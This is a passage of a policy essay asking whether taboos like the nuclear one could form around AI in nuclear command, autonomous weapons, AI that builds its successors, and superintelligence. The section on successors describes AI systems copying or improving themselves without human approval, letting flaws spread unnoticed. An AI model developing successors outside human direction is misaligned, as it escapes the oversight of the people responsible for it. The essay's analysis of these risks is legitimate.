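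The principle's main weakness is that a government could follow it and still leave a president little to decide. AI systems might interpret the satellite data, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response within the few minutes a president would have. Speakers at the Nuclear Ban Forum in late 2026 warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said that AI is entering so many parts of the process that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

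Nuclear command systems are also secret, so other countries could not easily check whether a government was keeping its promise. A taboo could still influence the officers and engineers who design these systems, much as McNamara's views influenced American procurement in the 1960s. But it would be much harder to enforce from outside than the taboo on nuclear use.

### Weapons that select and attack people

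Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013 that now has more than 300 member organisations, wants a treaty to prohibit some of them and restrict the rest. Its moral argument is easy to grasp. According to UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls letting machines kill people a "moral red line". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states voted in October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

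Three weeks later, those negotiations failed to start. The 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, under rules that let any one of them block a decision. Seven countries proposed talks on binding rules, and no major military power led the effort. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and it need not be binding.

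Russia was the most obstructive, but the United States and Israel also opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which draws on *The Guardian*, adds that Britain, France, Germany and Japan preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. China risked little by taking this position as long as Russia was certain to block a protocol.

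The American delegates in Geneva pointed out that Trump and Xi had just discussed human control over such weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the agreement from that meeting had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. A rule that rivals can accept without slowing their work on AI is a promising basis for a norm. But Bessent ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", so the rule might not cover a single drone attacking a single soldier. RBC-Ukraine reports that in September American and Russian delegates had also removed a UN draft's requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

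Governments have agreed on something weaker. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the experts who have discussed these weapons under the convention agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Responsibility does not require control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody is directing.

Precedent helped the nuclear taboo, but it may now work against the campaigners. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). If armies get used to such weapons before 2028, a treaty would have to end an established practice instead of confirming a habit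 of not using them.

Campaigners could bypass the convention, as governments did when they banned land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons, but it might still make the weapons disreputable. If Britain and France changed their positions, they could matter as much as they did for land mines.

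### AI that develops its successors

A taboo on using AI to launch missiles or attack people would resemble the nuclear taboo, which forbids using nuclear weapons. A taboo on building some kind of AI would go further and forbid having the technology at all.

One proposal is to forbid AI systems from developing more capable successors without human direction. Otherwise, people might not notice a dangerous flaw until several generations of systems had inherited it. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In April 2025 OpenAI said that if one of its models could fully automate AI research, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company can change such a promise.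 Trahan's draft of the FRONTIER Act would require only disclosure and audits.

This candidate meets almost none of the six conditions. The work happens inside companies, where the public sees neither harm nor restraint. It is also hard to draw a clear line, because AI already writes software for the people who build AI, and they can hand over more of the work gradually. A rule could require a person to approve each new model, but that person might approve a design without understanding it. A president with only a few minutes to confirm a computer's advice faces the same problem, but the engineers also have a commercial reason to say yes.

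### Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition goes further. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. They had all signed the extinction statement of 2023, which warned of the danger from AI but did not call for a halt to its development.

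The signers asked for a conditional ban, which differs from a taboo. People who think nuclear first use is wrong don't expect to change their minds if the bomb's engineering improves. Under the statement's terms, people would argue about whether the science was good enough, and AI companies employ many of those best able to judge.

Americans seem to favour limits on AI. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before the statement, and 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, and the institute was campaigning for limits when it sponsored the survey.

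Gallup, which had no such campaign, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules and 9 percent preferred speed. This is better evidence that Americans will accept a slower pace, but the question covered data security as well as safety and did not mention superintelligence. The exit poll of November 2026 shows that the subject now matters at elections, but it does not show what voters want.

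The nuclear surveys are a reason to be careful with all these numbers, because people's answers changed when the question included a tradeoff. The only tradeoff in Gallup's question was slower AI development. Respondents might have answered differently if they had been told that China would build superintelligence first.

Protest groups have gained little from this opinion so far. In the summer of 2025, PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office and organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety promise. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a call by another group, ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. CND took years to build parliamentary support like this, but the AI groups' support has not stopped any company from training a model. Neither the employees' letter of September 2026 nor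 the accord that followed committed any company to avoid developing superintelligence.

Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence" may hurt the campaign against superintelligence more than it seems to. Campaigners need the word to mean something exceptional and frightening, but the American government now uses it for ordinary software.

### Could people draw the line anyway?

Sceptics have three reasons to doubt that a taboo on building advanced AI could form. First, AI is worth a great deal of money, while nuclear explosives never found a profitable civilian use. After the Shenzhen summit, Frudd reports, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Second, AI capability increases by degrees, so a company can always say that its next model is only slightly better than the last. Third, instruments around the world can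 detect a nuclear explosion, but a forbidden training run may look like any other work in a data centre. Hatz cites the researcher Baker, who thinks monitoring chips could make cheating about as hard as it was under nuclear treaties, but only if governments develop the methods in advance.

Campaigners can reply that people had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons too. Explosive power is also a matter of degree, and the smallest nuclear weapons of the Cold War came close to the largest conventional bombs. Dulles argued that this overlap made the distinction false, but he lost that argument.

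This is a good answer to the objection about degrees, but it works less well for superintelligence. Defenders of the nuclear line could point to a physical difference, because a weapon either releases energy from atomic nuclei or does not. Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons offer a similarly clear distinction, since a person either made the decision or did not, though outsiders can't easily find out which. For superintelligence, governments would first have to agree on a test for what counts, and companies would then have a reason to build systems just below the threshold.

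The reply also does not address the money involved or the rivalry between countries. Rabitz, in *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025), argues that early rules face the collective action problem and late ones face lock-in. Truman avoided this problem in 1946 because he could remove the bombs from military control without asking another government. An American president could still forbid his own forces to automate a nuclear launch or to use weapons that select human targets. But if he forbade American companies to build superintelligence, he would have to persuade voters that China would stop too, or that it was worth stopping alone.
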